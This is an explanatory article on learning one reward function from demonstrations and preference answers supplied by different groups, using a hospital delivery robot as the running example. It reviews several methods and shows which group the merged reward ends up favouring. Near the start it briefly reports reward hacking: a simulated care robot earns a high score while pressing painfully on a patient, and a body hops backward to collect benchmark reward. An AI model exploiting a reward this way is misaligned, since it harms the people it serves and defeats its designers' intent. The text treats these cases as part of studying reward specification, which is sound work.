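# Whose reward function is learned when demonstrations and preference answers come from different people?

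## What does it mean to learn one reward from demonstrations and preference answers?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system uses what people do and say to estimate what it should aim for. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make some number as large as possible. That number comes from a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or action, higher for better. In a board game the rule is easy to write, with one point for a win and none for a loss. For most tasks outside games, nobody can write the rule with confidence, so people give evidence about it instead. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, which the system treats as evidence of what that person wants. A preference answer is a person's statement of which of two results is better.

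Some methods learn a reward function from demonstrations alone or from preference answers alone. A hybrid reward learner fits one reward function to both together. When the same people gave the demonstrations and the preference answers, it is fairly clear whose wishes that function should express. Often the demonstrators and the answerers are different people, who may want different things, and then it is not clear at all.

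### A robot that has to be both fast and quiet

A hospital case will serve for all the definitions. A robot carries medicine and blood samples from the pharmacy to a ward, which is ordinary work for such machines: Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, list both among the loads of hospital service robots. The faster this robot drives, the more noise it makes. Nurses teach it by steering it along the corridor, and those runs are the demonstrations. Patients watch recordings of two runs and say which they would rather have outside their door, and those are the preference answers. The simplest reward function for the robot is a weighted sum,

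R(run) = w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much speed matters.

Picking a value for w may be hard for the hospital, because a ward manager can be certain that both things matter without knowing whether w is 0.6 or 0.8. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng argued for learning from an expert's behaviour partly because, in a task such as driving, it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off the different things one wants. More than twenty years later, Shi and Knox (2026) observe in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that even expert practitioners commonly arrive at a reward function by trial and error. In the method they propose, a person sets the weights by answering preference questions.

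A written reward can also leave something out, which is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the reward function that came with the simulation, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. In another simulation, a body that hopped along facing backward earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as a good learner would earn by walking or crawling properly. Descriptions of such tasks usually state the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), even well-considered stand-ins for the true goal often produce the wrong behaviour once a program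 optimises them hard.

The same gap exists for language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model's writing as a decision problem in which each action adds a word or part of a word to the text. Everything in this problem is easy to specify except the reward. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so the reward has to come from human data.

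### Two models of how people choose

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a learner needs some assumption about how the two are related. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour, where whatever the expert does is best by the expert's own reward. Nurses don't always act optimally, because they hurry or misjudge a corner. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists optimality as one of three standard assumptions. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones.

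In this invented example, the robot can make three runs, each scored out of five for speed and quiet. The last three columns give each run's reward for three possible values of w.

| Run | Speed | Quiet | R if w = 0.8 | R if w = 0.5 | R if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Take a nurse whose weight on speed is 0.8. The Boltzmann model, also called the softmax model, gives the probability that she demonstrates run a as

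p(a | R) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(b)),

where the sum runs over every run b that she could have steered. The exponentials turn rewards into positive numbers and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, she demonstrates the fast run with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³ + e¹) = 54.6 / 77.4, or about 0.71. She steers the medium run about a quarter of the time, and the slow one hardly ever.

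The consistency parameter, β, measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a person with β = 0 chooses at random, while one whose β goes to infinity always picks the best option. At β = 0, our nurse would steer each of the three runs a third of the time, whatever she wanted. At β = 2, her chance of steering the fast run is 0.88. Since β always appears multiplied by R, doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. To estimate β separately from the scale of the rewards, Ghosal and colleagues first ask people to act on a reward function that the researchers have chosen, which leaves β as the only unknown. They also note that answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration, in which case β should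 be higher for the answers.

Other rules also favour better options, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason to use exponentials. If we assume that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average, and otherwise assume as little as possible (in the technical sense of maximum entropy), the softmax formula follows. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

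Steering involves many small actions, and a nurse who slows down before a corner gives up speed now for a smooth turn later. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual treatment, which applies the softmax at every step and multiplies the resulting probabilities. It scores each action by the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that action onward, instead of by the action's immediate reward. For the three-run robot, which makes only one choice, this is equivalent to the formula above.

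A preference answer is a choice between two options, and the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, is the softmax with two terms in the denominator:

p(A over B | R) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)])).

The right-hand form shows that the probability of preferring one run depends only on the difference in reward. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses this form without β. A patient whose weight on speed is 0.2 gives the slow run a reward of 4 and the fast run a reward of 1. With β = 1, this patient prefers the slow run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. A patient whose weight is 0.5 finds the two runs equally good and prefers each with probability 0.5.

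So the two models are one model with different sets of options, which is Jeon and colleagues' main point. They still differ in practice, because the answerer's options are shown on the screen, while the learner has to guess which options the demonstrator had in mind. If the nurse has never heard that the robot has a slow mode, a learner that counts the slow run among her options will take her medium run as evidence that she prefers medium to slow.

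### Multiplying the evidence together

There is a good reason to want both kinds of data. A demonstration covers a whole run, but it bears mainly on the situations that the demonstrator happened to pass through. A preference answer can go straight to the point that is still in doubt, though as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, note, a choice between two runs yields at most one bit of information. Bayes' rule combines them. Start with a prior p(R), the learner's initial spread of belief over possible reward functions, then multiply by the probability of each piece of evidence:

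p(R | data) ∝ p(demonstrations | R) × p(answers | R) × p(R).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and we divide at the end so that the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying is valid if the pieces of evidence are independent given R, meaning that someone who already knew R could not predict the patients' answers any better by looking at the nurses' runs.

In this example, the learner receives one fast demonstration from the nurse and one answer from the patient preferring the slow run to the fast one. It considers only three values of w, which it treats as equally likely at the start, and uses β = 1 throughout.

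| w | p(fast run demonstrated) | p(slow preferred to fast) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.705 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.500 | 0.137 | 0.672 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.953 | 0.033 | 0.164 |

The learner comes to favour w = 0.5, although the nurse's weight was 0.8 and the patient's was 0.2. Ten more such pairs of data would by themselves multiply the odds in favour of 0.5, against each of the other two values, by more than a million. With w = 0.5 the robot drives at medium pace, which may well be a decent compromise for this ward, but nobody proposed it as one. It is a result of the calculation, which could favour a different weight if the two groups had different values of β or supplied different amounts of data.

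The method learns one reward because the same R appears in both likelihoods. This is the shared-reward assumption, that people with the same reward function produced all the data. Jeon and colleagues' general formula multiplies over any number of signals, and each signal i has its own set of options and its own βᵢ, but the reward r has no index. Baur and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, describing their method as inference over a "shared latent reward function", where "latent" means that nobody observes it directly.

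One can also write the formula without the assumption. Give the nurses a reward function R_N and the patients a reward function R_P:

p(R_N, R_P | data) ∝ p(demonstrations | R_N) × p(answers | R_P) × p(R_N, R_P).

The usual posterior is the special case in which the prior gives zero probability to every pair where R_N and R_P differ. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so however many fast demonstrations and slow-favouring answers the learner sees, it cannot conclude that nurses and patients want different things and has to attribute the disagreement to noise.

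### Who stands behind R

How much harm the assumption does depends on where the data came from. Suppose one nurse steers the robot in the morning and judges recordings in the afternoon. Bıyık and colleagues designed their method for this situation. A user's demonstrations give the robot a first belief about the weights, and each later answer from the same user sharpens it. A single R is natural here because it describes a single person, and w = 0.5 would be a sensible guess about someone who showed one thing and said another. But the assumption can still do harm, because people may act differently from how they want a machine to act for them. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Basu and others suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. The nurse may likewise steer fast because she has a delivery to finish, and still prefer, on reflection, a robot that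 moves slowly.

Suppose instead that the hospital recruits all the nurses and patients on the ward and randomly assigns each person to steer or to answer. Individuals still differ, so R can no longer be any one person's reward function. At best it summarises a mixed population, and demonstrations and answers may summarise that population differently, which is a further problem. But the demonstrators and the answerers now differ only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the samples grow, so if R represents anyone, it represents the people on that ward as a group.

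In the running case, the nurses steer and the patients answer, so the kind of data and the kind of person coincide completely. If the runs the nurses demonstrate differ from the runs the patients prefer, the two groups might have different rewards. But steering might equally be harder than answering, or one of the choice models might be wrong, and the posterior above can't distinguish these explanations. Surveys have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Madi, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of a robotic system for nursing care*, asked 27 nurses, 20 care recipients and 20 relatives about a robotic arm that holds patients' limbs at the bedside. The nurses saw the arm live and the others saw a video, so a difference in their opinions could come from the role or from the medium. The nurses' remarks do suggest that pace is a concern on wards. They called the arm's movements gentle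 and cautious, and some thought its slowness would take too much time.

The two groups don't have to be divided by job title. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, summarises fieldwork by Mutlu and Forlizzi on an autonomous delivery robot in an obstetrics unit and an acute medical ward. Staff in the two settings differed in how much they accepted the robot and saw a benefit in it, and people on the medical ward hardly tolerated it. A hospital that took demonstrations from one of these settings and preference answers from the other would be in the same position as one that split them between nurses and patients.

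Jeon and colleagues concede in their paper's broader impact statement that most systems have several stakeholders and that how to aggregate preferences ethically is an open problem. Their formula, like every formula of this type, still returns a reward function whether or not the people who supplied the data agree. If the nurses put a weight of 0.8 on speed, the patients put 0.2, and the formula returns 0.5, whose reward function is that, and what would entitle the hospital to run its robot on it?

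## Where do existing methods assume one reward, and who supplied their data?

The calculation for the ward robot had three candidate values of w and two pieces of data. Published methods estimate reward functions with far more unknowns, but they combine the evidence in much the same way. Some robotics methods form an initial belief about the reward function from demonstrations, then revise it with preference answers. Language models usually go through separate rounds of training, first on demonstrations and then on preference answers. Several methods published since 2024 fit one reward function to both kinds of data at once. Each of these approaches has a step that would treat the nurses' runs and the patients' answers as evidence about the same reward function.

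### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe a method called DemPref for teaching robots. As on the ward, the reward is a weighted sum of features of each run. Palan and colleagues write it w · Φ(run), where Φ(run) lists the features and w is now a list with one weight for each. At the start DemPref treats all lists of weights up to a fixed size as equally likely. After n demonstrations its belief is

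p(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D w · [Φ(run 1) + … + Φ(run n)]),

which favours weights that give the demonstrated runs a high reward. The robot then generates two new runs, A and B, and the person picks one. The program multiplies its belief by the Bradley–Terry probability of her choice, in which the consistency parameter is β_R. It generates each new pair so that either answer will rule out as much of the remaining belief as possible.

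The shared-reward assumption enters at this second step, which changes the consistency parameter from β_D to β_R but keeps w the same. A patient's answers would therefore correct the belief formed from a nurse's steering, as if the nurse had also given the answers, but more carefully.

The full version of DemPref depends on the assumption in another way. It shows the person the demonstration alongside two new runs and asks her to rank all three. Her favourite then replaces the demonstration in the next question. Palan and colleagues do this so that every question contains at least one run that reasonably reflects what the person wants. That is true if the person ranking the runs also gave the demonstration. If a nurse gave the demonstration and a patient ranks the runs, the patient may like the demonstration least, and the benefit only appears once the patient's favourite has replaced it.

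DemPref's designers had a single user in mind and call the learned reward function personalized. In their user study, 15 participants each spent about half an hour training a robot arm to reach for a target. They rated the DemPref robot as better at learning the behaviour they wanted than a robot trained on demonstrations alone. The user's own opinion is the right test of a personal reward, but it has no obvious equivalent on the ward, because the hospital would first have to decide whether to ask the nurses or the patients. All four of DemPref's authors also worked on Bıyık and colleagues' later method, which uses the evidence in the same order and also assumes a single user.

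### Training in stages

Palan and colleagues contrast their method with work by Ibarz and others (2018), who combined demonstrations and preferences to train programs on Atari video games. Palan and colleagues call the reward function in that work "collective", which suggests more than one contributor but doesn't specify who they were or whether the people who played also judged. This work became a model for others. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes training on demonstrations first and then fine-tuning with preferences as the current standard approach.

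The most widely used version is the pipeline for language models, which Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, set out in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are good responses to a set of prompts. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability.
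2. In reward modelling, developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward function to preference answers about pairs of responses.
3. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes so as to earn more of that reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy of the first stage. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

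No line in this pipeline fits one reward to both data sets, since only the answers go into the reward model. Li and colleagues show where the merging happens by working through a simple case with a fixed list of possible responses. If the first stage imitates perfectly, each response gets a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations. We can write those probabilities as a softmax of some reward function R_D, although nobody ever computes it. Let R_P be the reward function fitted to the preference answers. With the penalty multiplied by 1, the best policy for the third stage is

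π(response) ∝ π_first stage(response) × exp(R_P(response)) ∝ exp(R_D(response) + R_P(response)).

The finished system therefore behaves like a single Boltzmann chooser whose reward function is R_D + R_P, although nobody decided that the nurses' reward should be added to the patients'. Suppose the ward robot has only a fast and a slow run, the nurses demonstrate the fast one 80 times out of 100, and the patients prefer the slow one 80 times out of 100. Under R_D the fast run is better by log 4, about 1.39, and under R_P it is worse by the same amount. These differences cancel, so the robot drives fast half the time. Someone who saw only the finished robot would think its teachers didn't care about speed.

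The three stages don't require the same people to supply both data sets. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), attributes demonstrations to an expert, typically a human but sometimes a strong language model such as GPT-4, and preference answers to a human labeler. For InstructGPT, the best-known early example, OpenAI hired contractors to supply both.

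### One objective for everything

Li and colleagues object to the staged pipeline because its reward model ignores whatever the demonstrations reveal about people's preferences. Their alternative, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for the reward function that best explains both data sets. Write θ for all the adjustable numbers inside the reward model, R_θ for the reward function they produce, and π_θ for the policy that does best by R_θ, again with a penalty for leaving a starting policy. AIHF chooses θ to maximise

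L(θ) = c × (fit of π_θ to the demonstrations) + (fit of R_θ to the answers),

where each fit is an average log-probability and the constant c balances the two data sets (and, if they come from different people, perhaps the people as well). The shared-reward assumption is the single θ. In training, the program first improves the policy for the current reward. It then takes a demonstration and a response of the policy's own, and changes θ to raise the reward of the demonstration relative to the response. It also takes a pair from the preference data and raises the reward of the winner relative to the loser. Both changes go into the same θ, and the cycle repeats.

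Li and colleagues use a small example to explain why this should work better than training in stages. Two responses are equally good. There are 100 demonstrations, split 50–50, and ten preference answers, which happen to split 6–4. The staged pipeline chooses the first response with probability 0.6, because the evenly split demonstrations favor neither response and the ten answers alone determine the result. AIHF pools the counts and gets 56/110, or about 0.51, which is much closer to the true value of 0.5. In general, if p is the true probability of choosing the first response, the variance of the pooled estimate is p(1 − p) divided by the total number of demonstrations and answers, so it is smaller than the variance from either data set alone.

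The argument holds as long as everyone has the same p. If nurses choose the fast run with probability 0.8 and patients choose it with probability 0.2, the learner has two quantities to estimate. Pooling their answers still reduces the variance, but the estimate centers on a value between the two that describes neither group.

In experiments AIHF did better than the staged pipeline. Li and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, and used a separate reward model to score its responses. The average score was 1.17 with AIHF and 0.71 with the staged pipeline. With 10,000 preference pairs the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. A model with seven billion parameters trained with AIHF averaged 64.8% over six standard benchmarks, against 61.7% for a comparable model from the staged pipeline. AIHF's reward model gave the better of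 two responses the higher reward 72.6% of the time, against 71.2% for one fitted to preference answers alone. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning problems (76.8% against 69.2%), and on ordinary chat AIHF's reward model was slightly worse. Reasoning problems usually have a correct answer, so people's goals probably differ least on them.

Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, turns every piece of evidence into a ranking. A preference answer ranks one stretch of behaviour above another. A demonstration ranks above everything that the learning program has itself done so far. For each run in ranking j, the method uses the probability

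exp(β_j R(run)) / [exp(β_j R(run)) + Σ exp(β_j R(other))],

where the sum covers the runs that ranking j places below this one, and it multiplies all these probabilities together. The formula is a descendant of Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice, which treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible runs. In a complicated task there are far too many possible runs to sum over, so LEOPARD compares the demonstration only with runs that have actually taken place.

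LEOPARD lets β differ from person to person, but its R has no subscript, so everyone shares one reward, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. Brown and colleagues recommend using the same β for feedback of the same type from the same source, such as two preferences from one person.

Brown and colleagues also prove that if the part of LEOPARD's training loss that measures disagreement with the feedback (the negative logarithm of the product above) falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the data. On our ward, it could never fall that far. Suppose the robot has been driving slowly, so a nurse's fast demonstration ranks above the slow run, while a patient ranks the slow run above the fast one. No reward function can agree with both rankings, and each ranking it contradicts adds at least log 2 to the loss. The program will still return a reward function, because training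 stops once the loss levels off, whatever its value.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, repeating each 16 times. On Half Cheetah, in which a simulated body has to run, LEOPARD scored 5,650 from an even mixture of preferences and demonstrations, while the best score from learning in stages was 1,540. LEOPARD also beat the staged method on the other three tasks. It is less clear whether having both kinds of data helps. The mixture scored higher than either kind alone on two tasks, and demonstrations alone scored higher on the other two, mostly by margins within the range of chance.

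MAVRL, which Baur and colleagues published in 2026, accepts two further kinds of feedback: ratings on a scale, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts the robot. Its reward model is a neural network that gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each situation, so it represents a spread of belief over reward functions. Training maximises

Σ_m (average log p_m(data of type m | R)) − (penalty for moving away from the prior),

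where the average is over reward functions drawn from the current belief. A further term keeps R consistent with the program's estimates of future reward. Each type of feedback m has its own likelihood p_m. Preferences use Bradley–Terry, and for stops the chance of an interruption grows with the reward that the robot has already failed to earn. Unlike AIHF, MAVRL has no constant c for anyone to choose, because the amount of data and the assumed noise determine how much each type counts. The index m appears on the likelihood and on the data, and R has none.

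The table gives some of the results, averaged over ten repetitions. A score of 100 is about what a program achieves when it trains on the true reward, and 0 is what it achieves by acting at random.

| Task | Preferences only | Demonstrations only | Both | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
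| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Using all four types usually works very well. But demonstrations and preferences together beat the better of the two alone on only one task out of six, even though the combined learner had the data of both. Baur and colleagues also calculated the distance between the learned reward and the true one for the three grids. The combination looks somewhat better by this measure, since it came closer to the true reward than either type alone on two of the three.

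### Who demonstrated and who answered

| Experiment | Source of demonstrations | Source of preference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues, user study | Each participant | The same participant |
| Li and colleagues, smaller language models | Language models, whose responses human annotators had preferred | Human annotators |
| Li and colleagues, seven-billion-parameter model | Machine-generated conversations | GPT-4 |
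| Li and colleagues, simulated robots and film reviews | Programs trained on a known reward | Comparisons built from the same known reward |
| Brown and colleagues | Programs trained on a known reward | Simulated from the same reward, with one exception |
| Baur and colleagues | Simulated from a known reward | Simulated from the same reward |

People supplied both kinds of data only in the DemPref study, where each person gave both demonstrations and preference answers. For their smaller language models, Li and colleagues used a public collection of paired responses gathered by the company Anthropic. They took 10,000 of the preferred responses as demonstrations and kept other pairs as preference data. Language models wrote these demonstrations, and people only selected them. Li and colleagues don't describe the annotators, so we can't tell whose preferences the selection reflects. The larger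 experiment had no human teachers of either kind. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a machine-generated set of conversations, and the preference labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The demonstrations and labels therefore had different sources, but nobody checked whether those sources favoured the same things.

In the simulated experiments, the researchers generated both kinds of data from one reward function, nearly always without alteration, so the shared-reward assumption was true by construction. This is a reasonable test of whether a learner can recover a reward that exists, and the high scores of LEOPARD and MAVRL are good evidence that it can. But none of the experiments with AIHF, LEOPARD or MAVRL used two groups with different goals, so those scores are not evidence about a ward where there are two rewards to recover.

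The exception in the table, Cliff Walking, comes closest. In it, a program has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The true reward is −1 for each step, −100 for a fall and 5 for each step spent at the destination. Brown and colleagues' simulated answerer used the same penalty for a fall, but its score otherwise rose gradually from −1 to 5 as the program got nearer to the destination, to imitate a person's sense of which attempts are closer to success. So the demonstrator and answerer had different reward functions, although both wanted the program to arrive safely. LEOPARD scored −252 from preferences alone, 580 from demonstrations alone and 670 from the mixture, after Brown and colleagues removed a few extreme runs. At most this suggests that the method can still work when the answerer wants the same result as the demonstrator but scores the steps towards it differently, whereas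 nurses and patients who disagree about speed want different results.

Baur and colleagues tested another kind of mismatch by giving MAVRL the wrong noise level for its teachers. When the simulated answerers chose almost at random (β = 0.01) but the learner assumed β = 5, the score with all four types of feedback stayed at about 90 on the cliff grid and the sparse grid. Overestimating the demonstrator's reliability (β = 0.1 where the learner assumed 10) lowered the scores to 38 and 50, even though each grid had only one demonstration. Random answers largely cancel out, but if most patients want a quiet robot, their answers point the same way, and each additional patient shifts the learner's conclusion further.

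### The case for a single reward

The simplest justification for a single R is that there is a single user. Palan and colleagues take this position, as do Bıyık and colleagues, and it fits the nurse who steers in the morning and judges recordings in the afternoon. It doesn't extend to several people, and Zeng and colleagues, who include most of the AIHF team, give an example in which it fails even for answers alone. In hospital terms, one patient ranks three runs C, A, B from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third A, B, C. Each patient is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No reward function can fit these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Zeng and colleagues conclude that in such a case the Bradley–Terry model is valid only for the answers of one individual.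 Randomly assigning people to steering and answering, the second arrangement considered for the ward, would make the two groups alike on average but wouldn't remove this difficulty.

Another justification for assuming a single R would be a shared labelling guide. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback by stated criteria, including helpfulness and honesty, and a company can give all its contractors the same instructions. If the people who write demonstrations and the people who compare responses follow the same guide faithfully, a single R is a fair description of their data. R is then the reward function of the guide, or of whoever wrote it. This could hold even for separate groups of nurses and patients, if the hospital told both to judge runs by the hospital's standard for speed and noise. But the patients' answers would then no longer be evidence of what patients want, which was the reason for asking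 them.

The developers of these methods mostly argue that demonstrations and answers each supply information the other lacks. Baur and colleagues find the same for stops, which show what to avoid but not what to do. They also compared MAVRL with fitting a separate reward model to each type of feedback and averaging the results. On the grid with a trap, the average scored 47.3 and MAVRL scored 95.3. They say the average scored lower because separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales.

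This is a good reason to combine two kinds of evidence about one reward, so it applies to the single nurse and to contractors who share a guide. With random assignment, it applies to the extent that one reward function can describe the whole ward. It doesn't support the assumption that the reward is shared. The patients' answers do settle questions that the nurses' runs leave open, such as how the robot should behave in a corridor where no nurse has steered it, but those answers reflect what patients want.

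## Whose side does the merged reward take when the two groups disagree?

If nurses want one thing and patients another, no single reward function describes both groups, but the fitting procedure still returns one. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) found that even when no value describes the data correctly, as here, the estimate still "converges to a well defined limit" as data accumulate, though the limit may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. We can calculate this limit for the ward, and it depends on much more than the number of people on each side.

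### Where the errors cancel

Suppose every choice is between a faster run and a quieter one, and let a single number θ replace the weight w. A positive θ favours speed and a negative θ favours quiet. The faster run's reward exceeds the quieter run's by θ × d, where the feature difference d measures how far apart the two runs are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the faster run with probability σ(βdθ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

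The learner looks for the θ that gives all the recorded choices the highest total log-probability. At that maximum the slope is zero. Each choice contributes βd × (z − σ(βdθ)) to the slope, where z is 1 if the person picked the faster run and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is the model's error on that choice. With enough data, the average of z within group g settles at the group's true probability, σ(β_g d_g θ_g). The fit therefore converges to the value θ* that solves

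Σ_g n_g β_g d_g [σ(β_g d_g θ_g) − σ(β_g d_g θ*)] = 0,

where n_g is the number of choices from group g, not the number of people in it. At θ* the model expects nurses to pick the faster run less often than they do, and patients to pick it more often than they do. These two errors, each multiplied by nβd, cancel.

Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls θ* the "least false" value. It brings the model's choice probabilities as close as possible to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the questions. Hjort also shows that a Bayesian estimate has the same limit whatever the prior density, so the ward robot's posterior would also converge to θ*. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls this value pseudo-true and warns that it can be dangerous if the scientific question was about something else.

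*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to one annotator's answers converges to that annotator's reward. With several annotators, θ* may not match their average reward, because that average cannot always be estimated accurately. Maximum likelihood instead returns the closest single Bradley–Terry model.

We can see what kind of average θ* is by replacing the curve σ with a straight line near the solution. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability, so each bracket is roughly p_g(1 − p_g) β_g d_g (θ_g − θ*). Substituting this and solving gives

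θ* ≈ Σ_g I_g θ_g / Σ_g I_g, with I_g = n_g β_g² d_g² p_g(1 − p_g).

I_g is the Fisher information about θ in group g's data. An estimate of θ from that data alone would have a standard error of 1/√I_g. So the merged reward is approximately an average of the two groups' rewards, weighted by how precisely each group's data would determine θ on its own. The number of people in a group affects its weight only through the number of choices they make.

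### Twenty nurses and five hundred patients

Let θ be +1 for every nurse and −1 for every patient, with d = 0.5 and β = 1 throughout. Twenty nurses each steer one run, choosing between going faster and going more quietly at 50 points, for a total of 1,000 choices. Five hundred patients give one answer each.

A nurse picks the faster option with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622, and a patient picks it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Since β and d are the same for everyone, they drop out of the condition, and the fitted probability is just the overall share of fast choices:

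(1,000 × 0.622 + 500 × 0.378) / 1,500 = 0.541.

The log-odds of 0.541 are 0.164, and dividing by d = 0.5 gives θ* ≈ +0.33. The merged reward therefore favours speed, even though 96% of the 520 people are at θ = −1. The straight-line formula gives nearly the same answer, (1,000 − 500) / 1,500 = 0.333. The errors cancel, as they should, because the model is wrong by 0.082 on each of the nurses' 1,000 choices and by 0.163 in the opposite direction on each of the patients' 500.

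The table changes one thing at a time. In the second row, each nurse's choice has a weight of 1/50, so that every person has the same total weight.

| Arrangement | Condition at θ* | θ* |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice counts once | 1,000 [0.622 − σ(θ*/2)] + 500 [0.378 − σ(θ*/2)] = 0 | +0.33 |
| Every person counts once | 20 [0.622 − σ(θ*/2)] + 500 [0.378 − σ(θ*/2)] = 0 | −0.92 |
| Nurses have β = 2 and the learner knows it | 1,000 [0.731 − σ(θ*)] + 250 [0.378 − σ(θ*/2)] = 0 | +0.74 |
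| Patients compare runs with d = 1 | 500 [0.622 − σ(θ*/2)] + 500 [0.269 − σ(θ*)] = 0 | −0.29 |

The effect of a θ* of +0.33 on the ward depends on how the robot uses it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation condition for pooled preference answers. It then considers a finished system that chooses with the fitted probabilities and faces the same mix of questions as in training. Such a system has the same average effect on each person as one that answers each question by drawing a person from the data at random, in proportion to how many answers they gave, and choosing as that person would. On the ward, two-thirds of the draws would be nurses and one-third patients, and the robot would drive fast 54% of the time.

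Most reinforcement learning instead seeks the highest-reward behaviour. A robot that maximises the merged reward takes the faster run every time, because θ* is above zero. It would do the same if θ* were only +0.01, so the patients never get the run they prefer.

### How a group gains influence

By the formula for I_g, a group's influence grows with the number of its choices. A demonstration counts as many choices, because the usual likelihood multiplies together a probability for each step. If the same nurses, with the same preferences, had steered runs twice as long, they would have had twice the weight. The likelihood also treats the steps of a run as independent given the reward. But a nurse who is late for a delivery will hurry at all fifty steps for the same reason. Her run is weighted as fifty separate choices, though it probably provides much less information than fifty separate choices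 would.

People who choose more consistently also get more weight. In the third row of the table, the nurses choose with β = 2, which multiplies the weight of each choice by about four, since β enters squared. One nurse then counts for roughly 200 patients. This is reasonable if everyone has the same reward, because more reliable choices are better evidence of it. When rewards differ, people whose choices are noisier, perhaps because they are tired or in pain, have less say in how the robot behaves. If the learner wrongly assumes β = 1 for everyone, θ* rises further, to +0.92, because choices alone can't distinguish the nurses' reliability from stronger preferences.

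For the same reason, people can gain influence by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when answers have Bradley–Terry noise and the learner pools them, anyone does better by answering as if their preference were stronger than it is. If all 500 patients chose the quieter run every time, instead of 62% of the time, θ* would fall from +0.33 to −0.69. If the nurses responded by always steering fast, it would rise to +1.39, beyond what the nurses wanted.

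The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people. In the last row of the table, the patients compare runs that are twice as far apart, and the merged reward changes sides, even though no opinion has changed and the number of answers is the same. A question about two nearly identical runs gets close to random answers, which carry little information about θ. Widening the gap has diminishing returns, because p(1 − p) shrinks once the model can predict the answer. Hjort gives the example of two laboratories that study the same phenomenon but sample different cases. When the model is not exactly right, the laboratories are estimating different parameter values. Similarly, two hospitals with identical staff and patients could get robots that behave differently because their engineers chose different pairs of recordings.

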